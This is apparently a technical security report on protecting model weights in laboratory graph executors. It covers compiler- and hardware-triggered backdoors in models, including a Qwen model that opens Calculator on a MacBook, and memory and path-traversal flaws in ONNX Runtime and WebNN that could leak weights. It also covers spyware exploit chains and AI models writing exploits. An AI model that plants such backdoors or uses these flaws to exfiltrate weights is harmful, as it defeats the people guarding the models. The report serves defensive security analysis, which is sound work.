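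The researchers measured such differences with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU. They ran 100 test images through each of three image classifiers before and after compilation. The outputs always differed slightly, by at most about 10⁻⁶, but compilation never changed a classifier's answer. An engineer who ran this test would reasonably conclude that the compilers were working.

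Chen and colleagues then built models that exploit the difference. They split each model at an activation layer, which applies a simple function to every number. Many such functions return zero below a threshold and a larger number above it, so a tiny change near the threshold can become a large one after further multiplication. The researchers arranged for this to happen only after compilation and when the input contained a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. The layers after the split then gave the answer the attacker wanted.

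The tests covered six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. The trigger did no better than chance before compilation and worked 100% of the time afterwards. Four tools for detecting hidden behaviour found nothing in the models before compilation. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled models gave the same answers as the originals 100% of the time, so comparing the two versions on ordinary data would not have exposed the attack. The compilers were official, unmodified versions, and the attack didn't require them to have a bug in the usual sense.

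The same study also looked for accidental triggers in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found them in 31. It searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny difference could reverse them. If the gap between the two scores were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a shift of 10⁻⁷ would change about one answer in ten million. An attacker can search for such an input, but ordinary users will rarely encounter one.

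Hardware can produce the same effect. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CertiK using one of Alibaba's Qwen language models. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, the model answered "hello Mr Andersen" with a polite greeting. On a MacBook, the same weights and prompt made a coding agent open the Calculator app.

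The cause was how the two machines handled extremely small numbers. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ gave 2⁻¹²⁹ on the server and zero on the MacBook, and CertiK trained the model to behave differently depending on which result it got. TorchInductor has an optional setting that lets some of its generated kernels round such numbers to zero, so changing a compiler option might have a similar effect on the same hardware.

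### Wrong numbers and wrong addresses

Both attacks harm people who run a model they got from someone else, but they don't steal weights. In an executor, the attacker can already request almost any permitted calculation, so a slightly wrong answer gains them little, and the limits on how much data may leave still apply. Code that uses a wrong address is far more dangerous because it can read memory that no permitted calculation would return, or overwrite the code and data that enforce those limits.

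Cano and colleagues mainly searched XLA for wrong numerical results, and TransFuzz looked for both wrong results and crashes. These searches show that compilers often fail to preserve a program's meaning, but most of the errors probably wouldn't help a thief.

Address errors occur even in compilers whose developers expect hostile input. Wasmtime runs WebAssembly, a format designed to confine untrusted code to its own area of memory. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that Wasmtime's developers fixed two critical flaws in its compiler, Cranelift, that could let a hostile program escape. One affected only 64-bit Arm processors, so tests on other processors would have missed it. TorchInductor's developers have never claimed that it confines hostile code, and it passes its output to several other compilers.

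A wrong number can also lead to a wrong address. For example, a graph could subtract the result of the small formula above from 0.30000000000000004, multiply the difference by 2⁵⁴ × 1,000,000 and use the product as a position in a lookup. In the original order, the difference and the position are both 0. If a compiler subtracts 0.1 from 0.3 first, the difference is 2⁻⁵⁴ and the position is 1,000,000.

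A reviewer who read this graph, or ran it without compiling it, would see a valid lookup. After compilation, the lookup's safety would depend entirely on the check in the kernel. TorchInductor's assertion should stop the program on an Nvidia GPU, but the lookup would go ahead on an AMD GPU with the default settings.

Reviewers therefore have to examine the compiled code as well as the graph. TorchInductor makes this easier than most compilers do because its Triton kernels are readable text. A laboratory could write a small tool that rejects a kernel unless the tool can verify a bound for every load and store. The tool would catch a missing assertion or a wrong size in the text, but not errors that Triton, LLVM or ptxas introduced afterwards. To catch those, it would have to check the final machine instructions, which are much harder to analyse and, on Nvidia GPUs, only partly documented.

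## ONNX Runtime and graphs supplied by web pages

ONNX Runtime normally runs a new graph by calling kernels that Microsoft's developers compiled in advance, rather than generating machine code for it. A laboratory can therefore test the same kernels that a hostile graph would later use. Browser makers have begun to run graphs from web pages on ONNX Runtime, and these browsers are the closest working example of a system that runs graphs from strangers.

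### From an ONNX file to the kernels

An ONNX file stores a graph in Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format from Google. The toy model would contain these operations:

```
h = MatMul(x, W)
y = Add(h, b)
r = Gather(y, i)
```

An ordinary ONNX file also contains W and b. An executor would take only the operations from the researcher and add the weights itself.

ONNX Runtime parses the file and infers the shapes, using the ONNX project's library for standard operations and Microsoft's code for operations that Microsoft has added. It then rewrites the graph, for example by merging a matrix multiplication and an addition into one operation. It also uses ordinary kernels to calculate any part of the graph that depends only on stored numbers. A hostile file can therefore make kernels run while ONNX Runtime is still loading it.

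ONNX Runtime next divides the graph among back ends called execution providers, such as the one for Nvidia GPUs. Each provider takes the operations it supports, and the CPU normally gets the rest. An attacker can send an operation to the CPU, along with any weights it needs, by choosing a data type that the GPU kernels don't support. A laboratory that runs its models on GPUs therefore still has to trust the CPU kernels, unless it turns on the setting that forbids this fallback. The laboratory also has to reject EPContext nodes, which can carry a program already compiled for a particular back end.

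ONNX Runtime plans which results can share memory and calls the kernels in order. ONNX graphs can leave tensor sizes unspecified until run time, so each kernel has to check its own inputs, as in TensorFlow.

Fixes from 2026 affect nearly all of these stages. Most of those below come from ONNX Runtime's release notes.

| Stage | What ONNX Runtime does | Flaws fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Reads the operations and stored tensors | No check of a tensor's data size before reserving memory (1.25.0) |
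| Shape inference | Works out the shape of each result | An out-of-bounds write for EmbedLayerNormalization |
| Rewriting | Merges and simplifies operations | A denial of service while merging two operations (1.24.1); an unspecified flaw in the transpose optimiser (1.25.0) |
| Division among back ends | Assigns operations to processors and prepares their data | An overflow in preparing data for DirectML, a Windows back end (1.25.0) |
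| Memory planning | Decides which results can share memory | None listed |
| Kernels | Carry out the operations | Dozens of missing checks |

ONNX Runtime's *Fix heap OOB write in EmbedLayerNormalizationShapeInference* explains the shape-inference flaw. EmbedLayerNormalization prepares a text's tokens for the first layer of a language model. It has outputs 0, 1 and 2, and output 2 is optional. In some graphs that had only outputs 0 and 1, the inference code still wrote a shape for output 2, past the end of the output list. Loading the model was enough to trigger the write, so a laboratory that inspected incoming graphs by loading them next to the weights would have been exposed during the inspection.

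### Checked shapes and unchecked values

ArrayFeatureExtractor picks elements from a tensor by position. Its kernel checked whether a position was too high but not whether it was negative. In an example from ONNX Runtime's fix, position −10 returns data from before the start of the tensor. IvySyn found the same omission in TensorFlow's EditDistance operation, but that kernel wrote to the wrong memory instead of reading from it.

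The positions are an ordinary input, so an attacker could list thousands of negative positions and receive thousands of values from neighbouring memory in one result, including any weights in that part of the heap. The attacker wouldn't need to write the graph if a trusted model used the operation and let users choose the positions.

The GitHub user selenayang888 reported the flaw publicly in *Out-of-Bounds Read Leading to Heap Leak* and included a working example. Microsoft released the fix in version 1.24.2 on 19 February 2026. Copilot, an AI coding assistant, supplied part of the report's analysis, and the description of the fix contains a Copilot prompt, so such tools already help people find and repair these mistakes.

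Other kernels had the same weakness. RoiAlign, which cuts regions out of images, has an input that assigns each region to an image in a batch. ONNX Runtime's *Fix RoiAlign heap out-of-bounds read via unchecked batch_indices* describes a function that checked the shape of this input but never its values. Both the CPU and the GPU versions used the values directly to find data in memory.

A laboratory could leave out RoiAlign and ArrayFeatureExtractor, but its researchers might well need SparseSoftmaxCrossEntropy, which measures how much probability a model gave to the right answers. According to ONNX Runtime's *Fix out of bounds read issue in cross.entropy.cc*, the old kernel calculated

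loss[i] = −log_prob[i × D + label[i]] × scale[i],

where D is the number of possible answers and label[i] is the right one. (The source code calls the scale a weight, but it isn't one of the model's weights.) The kernel didn't check that the label was below D. With D = 3, i = 0 and a label of 1,000,000, it reads a number about four million bytes into a list that may hold only a few values. An attacker who sets the scale to −1 cancels the minus sign, so the loss is the stray number itself.

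Microsoft's developers also fixed flaws in several operations that language models use all the time:

| Operation | Use in a language model | Problem | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather (CPU) | Looks up the numbers for each token | A shortened integer led to out-of-bounds reads and writes | 1.24.3 |
| Gather (Nvidia GPU) | The same | A 32-bit overflow | 1.26.0 |
| RotaryEmbedding | Encodes each token's position in the text | No check on the position numbers | 1.25.0 |
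| Attention | Relates tokens to each other | An out-of-bounds write through the mask, which marks tokens to ignore | 1.26.0 |
| GroupQueryAttention | A cheaper form of attention | No bounds check on the text lengths | 1.26.0 |

The toy model uses Gather for its lookup, so even a very short list of permitted operations would have included it. A lookup of 140,000 rows with 16,384 numbers each produces more elements than a signed 32-bit integer can represent. The 13 bugs GPU-Fuzz found were all in operations that a text-only model does not need, but these fixes show that essential operations had memory errors too.

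The 1.26.0 entries come from release notes that a language model wrote, and Microsoft's developers say they verified only the list of contributors. But each entry includes the number of a public change, so a laboratory can check the code.

The search was still turning up flaws in August 2026. The release notes for ONNX Runtime 1.29.0 list 12 changes that add missing checks on ranks, shapes and settings, and nine more that harden memory access on Nvidia GPUs. The GPU changes cover transposition and two common forms of normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. Much of this code was several years old, so the large number of fixes is probably due more to a more thorough search than to a decline in quality. The code's age also means that anyone who searched with similar tools in 2025 could have found many of the same flaws first.

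### Files outside the model's folder

Protocol Buffers limits a message to two gigabytes, so large ONNX models keep their tensors in separate files. The model file gives a path, a starting point and a length for each one. ONNX Runtime was supposed to open only files in the model's own folder. But Safety's *PyPI* (2026), an entry in a commercial database, describes how the path could point to a file elsewhere on the machine, either by being absolute or by using two dots to move up to the parent folder.

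This would let an attacker steal weights from an executor without corrupting memory. The hostile graph would declare a tensor of bytes, give the path of the laboratory's weights file as its source, and return the tensor as output. A list of permitted operations wouldn't stop it, because ONNX Runtime reads the file while loading the tensor, without using any operation in the graph.

Microsoft's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.24.1, in February 2026, but needed several attempts to cover every route. In March, version 1.24.3 corrected the check for models that ONNX Runtime receives as bytes in memory, which is how an executor would probably receive graphs over a network. In August, version 1.29.0 closed a similar gap in the code that updates the weights of a model already compiled for TensorRT, Nvidia's engine for running trained models. That code had checked the path only under certain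 conditions.

OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) describes a related problem in the separate ONNX library, where a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, could lead the library outside the model's folder. ONNX's *External Data Security* also covers hard links, which look like normal files, and links in parent folders. An attacker who can send only a graph can't create links on the executor's machine, so links are mainly a danger when the executor unpacks an archive from a researcher. A message format without file names avoids all these problems.

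### What Microsoft and the ONNX project promise

Microsoft does not appear to have published a policy on untrusted models for ONNX Runtime, but its developers treat hostile models as a real threat. They list many of these fixes under security, and the description of the RoiAlign fix mentions "maliciously crafted ONNX models". TensorFlow's current policy would not count such a flaw as a vulnerability unless someone could exploit it through an ordinary published model.

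A laboratory still can't count on this practice, because Microsoft hasn't promised to keep it. The release notes also list most fixes only by change number, so engineers who relied on a CVE database would miss many of them.

The ONNX project has made a clearer commitment about its own library in its security assurance case (ONNX, 2026). It aims for memory-safe parsing of untrusted files and also considers shape inference, validation and version conversion to be memory-safe. It doesn't promise to stop a file from using up memory or processing time, and it excludes its reference runtime, a simple program for running ONNX graphs. The February 2026 draft also explicitly excluded ONNX Runtime as a separate project.

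This commitment would cover the first part of an executor's work, but shape inference has already failed to meet it. OSV's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026) reports an out-of-bounds read in ONNX's shape inference for convolutions and pooling, in versions up to 1.21.x. An exploit is public, though the entry rates the flaw only 2.1 out of 10. ONNX Runtime 1.25.0 uses ONNX 1.21.0, so it may have had the same flaw.

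The faulty function is in a file of older definitions, which the library keeps so that old models still work. Each ONNX file specifies which version of the operations it uses, so an attacker can specify an old one. An executor could avoid much of this code by accepting only the latest version.

A program that loads an ONNX file has to call the library's checker separately to validate it. The developers describe the checker as best-effort and say it can pass an invalid operation. They also say their fuzzing is at an early stage. An older copy of ONNX's security policy makes operators responsible for isolating untrusted work.

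### A graph from a web page

Browsers have to accept code from anyone. The Web Neural Network API (WebNN) lets a web page describe a graph that the browser runs on the user's hardware. A video-calling site could use it to blur the background without sending the video to a server. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, *Web Neural Network API* (2026), is still a draft, and its editors work at Intel and Microsoft.

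The page's JavaScript calls a graph builder, which records operations without running them. When the page has finished the graph, the browser fixes the shapes and compiles it. The page then supplies inputs and starts the calculation. Every operation comes from a fixed set, and developers who need something else have to build it from those operations. A page can't register native code or name a file on the user's disk.

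The standard leaves the bounds check on the actual data to the browser. Some back ends may not move an invalid position into range as XLA does, but the browser can insert a clamp before the lookup when it translates the graph. The draft still has a note for its editors to document which operations are prone to out-of-bounds access, so browser developers don't yet have a complete list.

W3C's design also makes it easier to withdraw a faulty native kernel. It defines complicated operations in terms of simpler ones where possible, so a browser can replace the kernel with a combination of others without breaking existing pages. A laboratory could prepare such replacements for its most complicated kernels. If a researcher reported a flaw in the attention kernel, for example, the executor could switch to separate multiplications and a normalisation step until the developers fixed it, although the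 model would run more slowly.

Under another rule, WebNN copies or transfers the memory of a weight tensor so that the page's script can't alter it during a calculation. A back end may assume that the weights stay the same, and changing them halfway through could cause undefined behaviour. An executor should likewise copy a researcher's whole message before checking it. Otherwise an attacker could send a valid shape and replace it after the check.

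### Checking the graph in a second process

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, runs each page's JavaScript in a tightly confined process called a renderer. According to *WebNN*, an early change to Chromium's code, the WebNN service runs in the separate GPU process, which Chromium also uses for graphics. The renderer sends the GPU process a description of the graph.

The service has to check this description even if the renderer has already done so, because an attacker who has taken over the renderer can skip its checks and send any message. Chromium's service therefore has its own graph builder, which uses a shared validation library and arithmetic that detects overflow.

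The service then writes a new graph for a back end. Chromium has separate code for ONNX Runtime, LiteRT, Apple's Core ML and DirectML. According to WebNN Docs' *Browser Compatibility*, LiteRT works on most systems, whereas ONNX Runtime requires a recent version of Windows 11 and an experimental setting. ONNX Runtime never receives a file from the page. Chromium determines which ONNX operations to use and how to write them, so most of the strange files that ONNX Runtime's parser could mishandle never arise, and the page cannot name an external data file.

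This arrangement closely resembles the simple message format and small parser described earlier, and in Chromium it supports real models and several back ends. Chromium's developers maintain a fuzzer for the messages that the renderer sends to the service, which tests the boundary an attacker would use.

*rustnn* (2025) describes an independent Rust implementation of WebNN that has a similar design and is meant for Firefox. Its core turns the page's graph into a hardware-independent form, and converts it for ONNX Runtime, Core ML or TensorRT only when the graph runs. A laboratory could use a similar core for its checks. Rust would prevent most memory errors in that core, but the back ends would still run the same kernels.

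### Limits of the browser's sandbox

Valid graphs can still trigger flaws in the back ends. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2025) names this as WebNN's main security risk, because WebNN exposes the underlying frameworks to potentially malicious content. Chromium's developers rely on fuzzing and a sandbox around the GPU process. They compare the risks to those of WebGPU, which lets pages run their own small programs on the GPU, though WebNN graphs can express less.

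The sandbox around this process is weaker than the one around a renderer. Chromium's security researchers give four reasons why attackers find the GPU process attractive:

- Web pages can reach many of its features directly.
- It handles complicated data, mostly in C++.
- It needs access to the graphics drivers in the operating-system kernel, so a sandbox can't cut it off completely.
- It loads native code from other companies into its own memory.

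The last three problems would be much the same for an executor on a GPU server. The first would also apply, but the graphs would come from researchers instead of web pages.

Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for version 128, lists the GPU process as unsandboxed on Android and on Linux other than ChromeOS. Most servers for large models run Linux, so a laboratory would have to write and test its own sandbox rather than copy Chromium's settings.

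Chromium's early WebNN change went through a security review, but the closest detailed study its security team has published is about WebGPU. Chromium's *WebGPU Technical Report* describes bugs in graphics code as especially useful for escaping the browser's sandbox, because that code is complicated, works closely with drivers and is written in languages that don't prevent memory errors. WebNN's kernels share all three traits. The comparison is limited, though, because a WebGPU page supplies its own program, while a WebNN page has to choose from fixed operations.

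### Flaws in WebNN

Chrome's developers fixed at least four vulnerabilities in WebNN or the wider WebML component in the first half of 2026. WebNN was still experimental in January, when its developers postponed a public trial because of problems that blocked the release.

| Flaw | Fixed in | Problem | Possible result | Chromium's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3920 | Chrome 146 | Out-of-bounds memory access in WebML | Heap corruption | High |
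| CVE-2026-11063 | Chrome 149 | Poor validation of input on Windows | Escape from the sandbox | Medium |
| CVE-2026-14069 | Chrome 150 | Integer overflow | Disclosure of process memory | Low |
| CVE-2026-14070 | Chrome 150 | Uninitialised memory or integer overflow | Not clear | Low |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-3920 chromium-browser* (2026) describes the first flaw as one that a web page could potentially exploit. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-11063*, an attacker using the second flaw first had to take over the renderer and could then potentially use WebNN to leave the sandbox. The service's own checks are supposed to prevent this, so the flaw is evidence that a second round of validation can also be incomplete. The public descriptions don't specify whether the missing check was in Chromium's code or in a back end.

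Averlon, a security company, rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-11063* (2026) gives a draft score of 8.2 and Chromium rates it medium severity. Chromium's rating probably reflects the attacker's need for another flaw first. In a laboratory, a compromised research machine would give the attacker that first step, so the higher scores would fit better.

One of the lowest-rated flaws could be the most useful for stealing weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14069* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an integer overflow that could reveal sensitive information from process memory. In a browser, the attacker might learn an address or a fragment of another page's data, but in an executor the same memory would contain the weights. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-14070 chromium-browser* (2026) may describe a similar leak. Its title refers to the use of uninitialised memory,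 which can contain data left over from earlier calculations, but its description gives an integer overflow as the cause.

All four have CVE numbers, and Chrome normally updates itself, so users get the fixes quickly. Chromium's developers accept that a hostile page may send any graph, and they treat the resulting memory errors as vulnerabilities. This is a much firmer commitment than TensorFlow's or PyTorch's developers make. However, it applies only to Chrome, and a laboratory that ran ONNX Runtime or LiteRT outside the browser would lose Chrome's checks and updates.

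### Whose secret the browser protects

A browser protects the user's machine from the graph. The page normally supplies its own weights, so Chromium and W3C have no reason to hide them from the page. The secrets are the user's files and data from other sites, most of which are outside the process that runs the kernels. In an executor, by contrast, the laboratory's secret is an input to the attacker's graph.

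| | WebNN in a browser | Executor in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | The page | The laboratory |
| Secret | The user's files and other sites' data | The weights |
| Location of the secret | Mostly outside the GPU process | Inside the process that runs the kernels |
| Results the sender may see | All of them | A limited part |
| What the attacker gains by controlling a kernel | A position from which to attack the rest of the machine | Access to the weights |

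Chromium's fixed set of operations, repeated checks and translation of the graph would all help a laboratory by making it harder to trigger a flaw in a kernel. Its sandbox would help much less once a kernel had failed.

WebNN also lets the page read every output, so Chromium has no equivalent of the limits an executor needs on its results. Even if Chromium's code had no flaws, a page could recover the toy model's nine weights with the same nine requests. A laboratory would have to write those limits itself and keep them out of reach of the process that runs the graph.

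The two also differ in scale. By December 2025, WebNN could run models on the CPU on every platform, but its support for GPUs and other accelerators was more limited. A browser model has to fit on one user's device, while the largest language models need many GPUs. The libraries that carry data between those GPUs would add code that Chromium's developers have never had to expose to a hostile graph through WebNN.

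## What a state-level attacker can do with these flaws

Most memory errors in an executor only crash it. To steal weights, an attacker has to turn an error into a reliable way of reading the executor's memory or taking control of the program.

### From a crash to an attack

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of the gap between crashing a program and controlling it. The researchers ran Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale. The model caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps and a handful on the next two. It reached the highest step, full control, on ten programs, about one for every 60 lesser crashes.

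An attacker usually has to read memory first, because operating systems load programs at random addresses. An out-of-bounds read can reveal one address, and the attacker can often work out others from it.

A memory write is most useful to an attacker who controls both where it goes and what it contains. PyTorch's `_remove_batch_dim` allowed both. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, that writes a few bytes outside an array, and they think it would be hard to exploit.

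A single flaw rarely gives attackers everything they need, so they combine several. One might reveal a memory address, another might let them change memory, and a third might let them escape the sandbox. Severity scores usually cover each flaw alone, so they can understate what it adds to such a chain.

Attacking an executor can require much less of this work. Spyware on a phone has to run code to send anything back, whereas an attacker who writes a graph receives its result anyway. A single out-of-bounds read, like the one in ONNX Runtime's ArrayFeatureExtractor, can therefore return weights directly. But copying a whole model this way would be slow. A trillion weights at two bytes each are two terabytes, so an attacker who read one megabyte per graph would need two million graphs. Taking control of the executor would be faster, because the attacker could then turn off any limit on results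 that the same process enforces.

### Why a graph suits an attacker

An out-of-bounds access reaches memory next to an array, so attackers try to influence what is stored there. Memory allocators place arrays according to their sizes and the order of the requests. An attacker who writes the graph chooses the sizes, the order and much of the contents, and can include thousands of harmless operations to arrange memory. XLA also fixes the positions of intermediate results within one large buffer when it compiles a graph. An attacker with the same version, settings and hardware can find out offline which results will be adjacent.

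A graph can also do calculations between the steps of an attack. If one operation reveals a memory address, later operations can add to it, compare it with other numbers and use the result. The attacker doesn't need to see the address or send a second graph. Most file formats don't allow this, though a few allow more than their designers realised.

### FORCEDENTRY

In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone and attributed it to NSO Group, which sells spyware to governments. The attack, known as FORCEDENTRY, worked without the activist clicking on anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, analysed it.

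The exploit arrived in a message as a file whose name ended in .gif. The file was really a PDF, but Apple's software ignored the name and worked out the format from the contents. This let strangers send input to the code for more than 20 image formats, probably hundreds of thousands of lines. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s for scanned black-and-white pages.

The flaw was an integer overflow like those in TensorFlow's kernels. The decoder added several sizes in a 32-bit integer, and the total wrapped around to a small number, so the decoder reserved too little memory. It then wrote past the end of that memory and changed the recorded height of the page it was drawing. The decoder used that height for its bounds checks, so later drawing commands could reach memory far outside the page.

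JBIG2 can combine the pixels of two images with logical operations such as AND and XOR. These operations are enough to build any digital circuit, and the attackers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer inside the image, with its own storage and a 64-bit adder. It searched the phone's memory and calculated the addresses that the attack needed. Beer and Groß called the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had seen. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021.

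The attackers still had to leave the decoder's sandbox. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the attackers did this without another memory error, by misusing features that Apple's own programs use to exchange objects. Hardware defences against memory corruption, including ones Apple hadn't yet introduced, would have had no effect on this stage.

### How far the comparison holds

Addition, comparison and lookup are ordinary graph operations, so an attacker who submits graphs wouldn't need to build a computer out of logic gates. They would still need an initial flaw to reach other memory, because correct kernels confine this arithmetic to the graph's own tensors.

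What an attacker can do after exploiting the first flaw depends on the executor's design. FORCEDENTRY worked because the decoder kept the page's height in memory and looked it up for each command. TensorFlow's and ONNX Runtime's kernels also read a tensor's shape from memory while they run, so an attacker who changed a stored shape could give every later kernel that used the tensor the wrong shape. When XLA or TorchInductor compiles a graph with fixed shapes, most of the sizes become part of the machine code, so there may be no stored shape to change.

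An overrun on a GPU would miss the record of a tensor's shape, because that record is normally in the CPU's memory while the tensor's numbers are in GPU memory. But the overrun could easily reach another tensor, including one that holds weights.

A more recent attack involved operations that are closer to tensor operations. Google Project Zero (2025) analysed images that attackers had aimed at Samsung phones from 2024 onwards. The images were in DNG, a format for unprocessed photographs that can include a list of operations for the phone to apply to the pixels. One operation adds a constant to a column, much like the tensor operation Add, and another replaces each value using a lookup table, much like Gather.

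Samsung's image library didn't check whether the colour plane an operation applied to existed. The image had three planes, but the file specified an addition in plane 5,125. This let the attackers add a chosen number to memory at a chosen distance from the image. An ordinary DNG file has a handful of operations, but this one had more than 25,000. Most of them arranged memory, and others worked out addresses that Android had randomised. The file supported seven versions of the library.

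An operation list that long would stand out in a photograph but not in a graph executor, where graphs with over 10,000 operations are common. A strict parser would still have rejected this file, because most of its entries used operation numbers that the DNG standard doesn't define. Samsung's library skipped those entries instead.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, points out that this attack needed only one flaw. The library ran inside a service that could already read all the phone's photos and videos, so the attackers didn't have to break out of that service to reach them. An executor has the same weakness because it can already read the model's weights.

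Some attacks of this kind don't depend on calculation. NSO Group later used another image format against iPhones. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) found that this exploit did not build another computer from image features, contrary to the analyst's initial guess. A laboratory therefore couldn't make a flawed executor safe just by removing the operations most useful for calculating addresses.

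Google Project Zero (2026) built a complete attack on a Pixel 9 phone that needed no action from its owner. The team was responding to doubts that flaws in Android's media decoders could be exploited in practice, which developers sometimes have about such flaws.

### Apple's Neural Engine

The attacks described so far used images, but researchers have also used compiled models to take over a machine. Apple's devices have a processor for machine learning called the Neural Engine. A compiler turns an app's model into a file for this processor, and a system service passes the file to a driver in the operating-system kernel. The service is supposed to accept only models that Apple's compiler produced or that Apple signed.

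*WeightBufs*, a 2022 exploit by the researcher simo36, combined four flaws to read and write the operating-system kernel's memory, which is enough to control the device.

| Flaw | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-32845 | Weak signature check on compiled models | The attacker's own model reaches the driver |
| CVE-2022-32948 | No check on an index into the weights | Out-of-bounds read |
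| CVE-2022-42805 | Integer overflow | Possible read of arbitrary memory |
| CVE-2022-32899 | Integer overflow | Out-of-bounds write |

Fuzzers keep finding mistakes like the last three in executors. The first matters to any laboratory that plans to compile graphs on one machine and run the signed results on another. Code that runs after such a signature check tends to assume its input is well formed, so the driver had little protection once the check failed.

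The attack worked fairly reliably on macOS 12 up to 12.4 and iOS 15 up to 15.5. simo36 advises rebooting the device first and leaving it idle, because other activity can disturb the arrangement of memory. A busy executor that many researchers share would be harder to attack in this respect.

Flaw labels can also be misleading. Rapid7's *OS X update for Apple Neural Engine (CVE-2022-32948)* (2022) describes the second flaw as an out-of-bounds read but warns that an app may be able to run code with kernel privileges.

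*Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*, a 2023 Black Hat talk by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, describes similar flaws in Samsung, Apple and Qualcomm AI processors. Samsung had added range checks to its driver and to the processor's software in 2021. The researchers bypassed one of the driver's checks by changing a number after the driver had checked it but before the processor used it. The processor's software also lacked address randomisation, so they knew in advance where everything would be in memory.

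Attackers had exploited another flaw in Samsung's driver, CVE-2022-22265, before the talk. This is evidence that they target machine-learning software when it offers a way into a device, although controlling a phone is a different goal from stealing weights.

### How often hardened engines fail

JavaScript engines are the best-studied programs that compile untrusted programs to machine code and run them immediately, as a graph compiler would have to do here. Chrome's engine, V8, has had far more security work than any machine-learning executor. It also has an internal sandbox that separates a web page's objects from the rest of the process, while the four executors have no such barrier between a graph's tensors and the weights.

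Attackers still exploit flaws in Chrome before Google fixes them. *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that Google fixed eight such zero-days in 2025, and *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) counts another eight in 2026 by 10 November. That averages about one every six weeks.

These totals cover the whole browser, but at least three of the 2026 flaws were in V8. Security Affairs' *Google fixes the fifth actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (2026) reports an out-of-bounds access. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* describes a type confusion, in which V8 treats one kind of object as another. Security Affairs' *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (2026) reports the most recent of the three, an out-of-bounds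 write.

Another of the eight was in Dawn, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' GPU programs. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) notes that an attacker had to take over the page's process before using this flaw, as with one of the WebNN flaws.

Charrier and colleagues report that Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days across all kinds of software in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, a historic low. They think hardening is working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding, so the real number may be higher.

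The same review shows that when a sandbox gets stronger, attackers turn to flaws in the operating system or in software for particular hardware. All the browser escapes it examined from 2025 used such flaws, including some in GPU libraries from Qualcomm, Arm and Apple, and none broke the sandbox's general design. In the Apple case, Chrome's translation layer gave the GPU driver the wrong size for a buffer, and the driver then accessed memory out of bounds. An executor would have the same kind of flaw if it passed a wrong size to one of Nvidia's closed libraries.

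Many attackers study Chrome because a good exploit works on all of its billions of users. Very few people have a reason to attack one laboratory's executor, so it might fail less often than every six weeks. But a state that wants the weights needs only one working attack, and the executor has had much less hardening than V8. Given Chrome's record, a graph compiler of similar complexity is unlikely to withstand an attacker with the budget in the draft SL5 standard for years.

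A government doesn't need its own experts to exploit these flaws. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more exploited zero-days to commercial spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups. Among the state groups, those linked to China used the most zero-days. They used at least ten, twice as many as in 2024.

### What AI has changed

Writing an exploit used to take a scarce expert weeks or months. Carlini and colleagues tested how well models could write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6, released only months earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws overnight and had complete exploits by morning.

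Finding flaws is also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any machine they can connect to, and several dozen other flaws. At that price, a thousand runs on each of the four executors would cost about $80,000, a small fraction of RAND's top price for a single zero-day.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results from two harder tests that university researchers built.

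| Test | Targets | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 fixed flaws in V8 | Ran its own code through 21 | None |
| ExploitGym | 898 fixed flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source software | Exploited 157 within two hours each | 15 |

ExploitGym turned some defences off, but ExploitBench left V8's internal sandbox in place. ExploitBench gave each model the flawed engine and the patch that fixed it. Anyone who follows the public changes to TensorFlow, PyTorch, XLA or ONNX Runtime likewise has both the flawed code and the fix.

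Exploit reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one attempt. The publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, using a plan that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complicated.

Every model in ExploitBench could trigger the flaws it was given, but Cheng and colleagues report that only the newer models made any progress towards exploiting them. For machine-learning executors, the ability to exploit flaws matters more than the ability to find them, because ordinary fuzzers already find plenty of flaws in kernels, while the skill to turn them into attacks was scarce.

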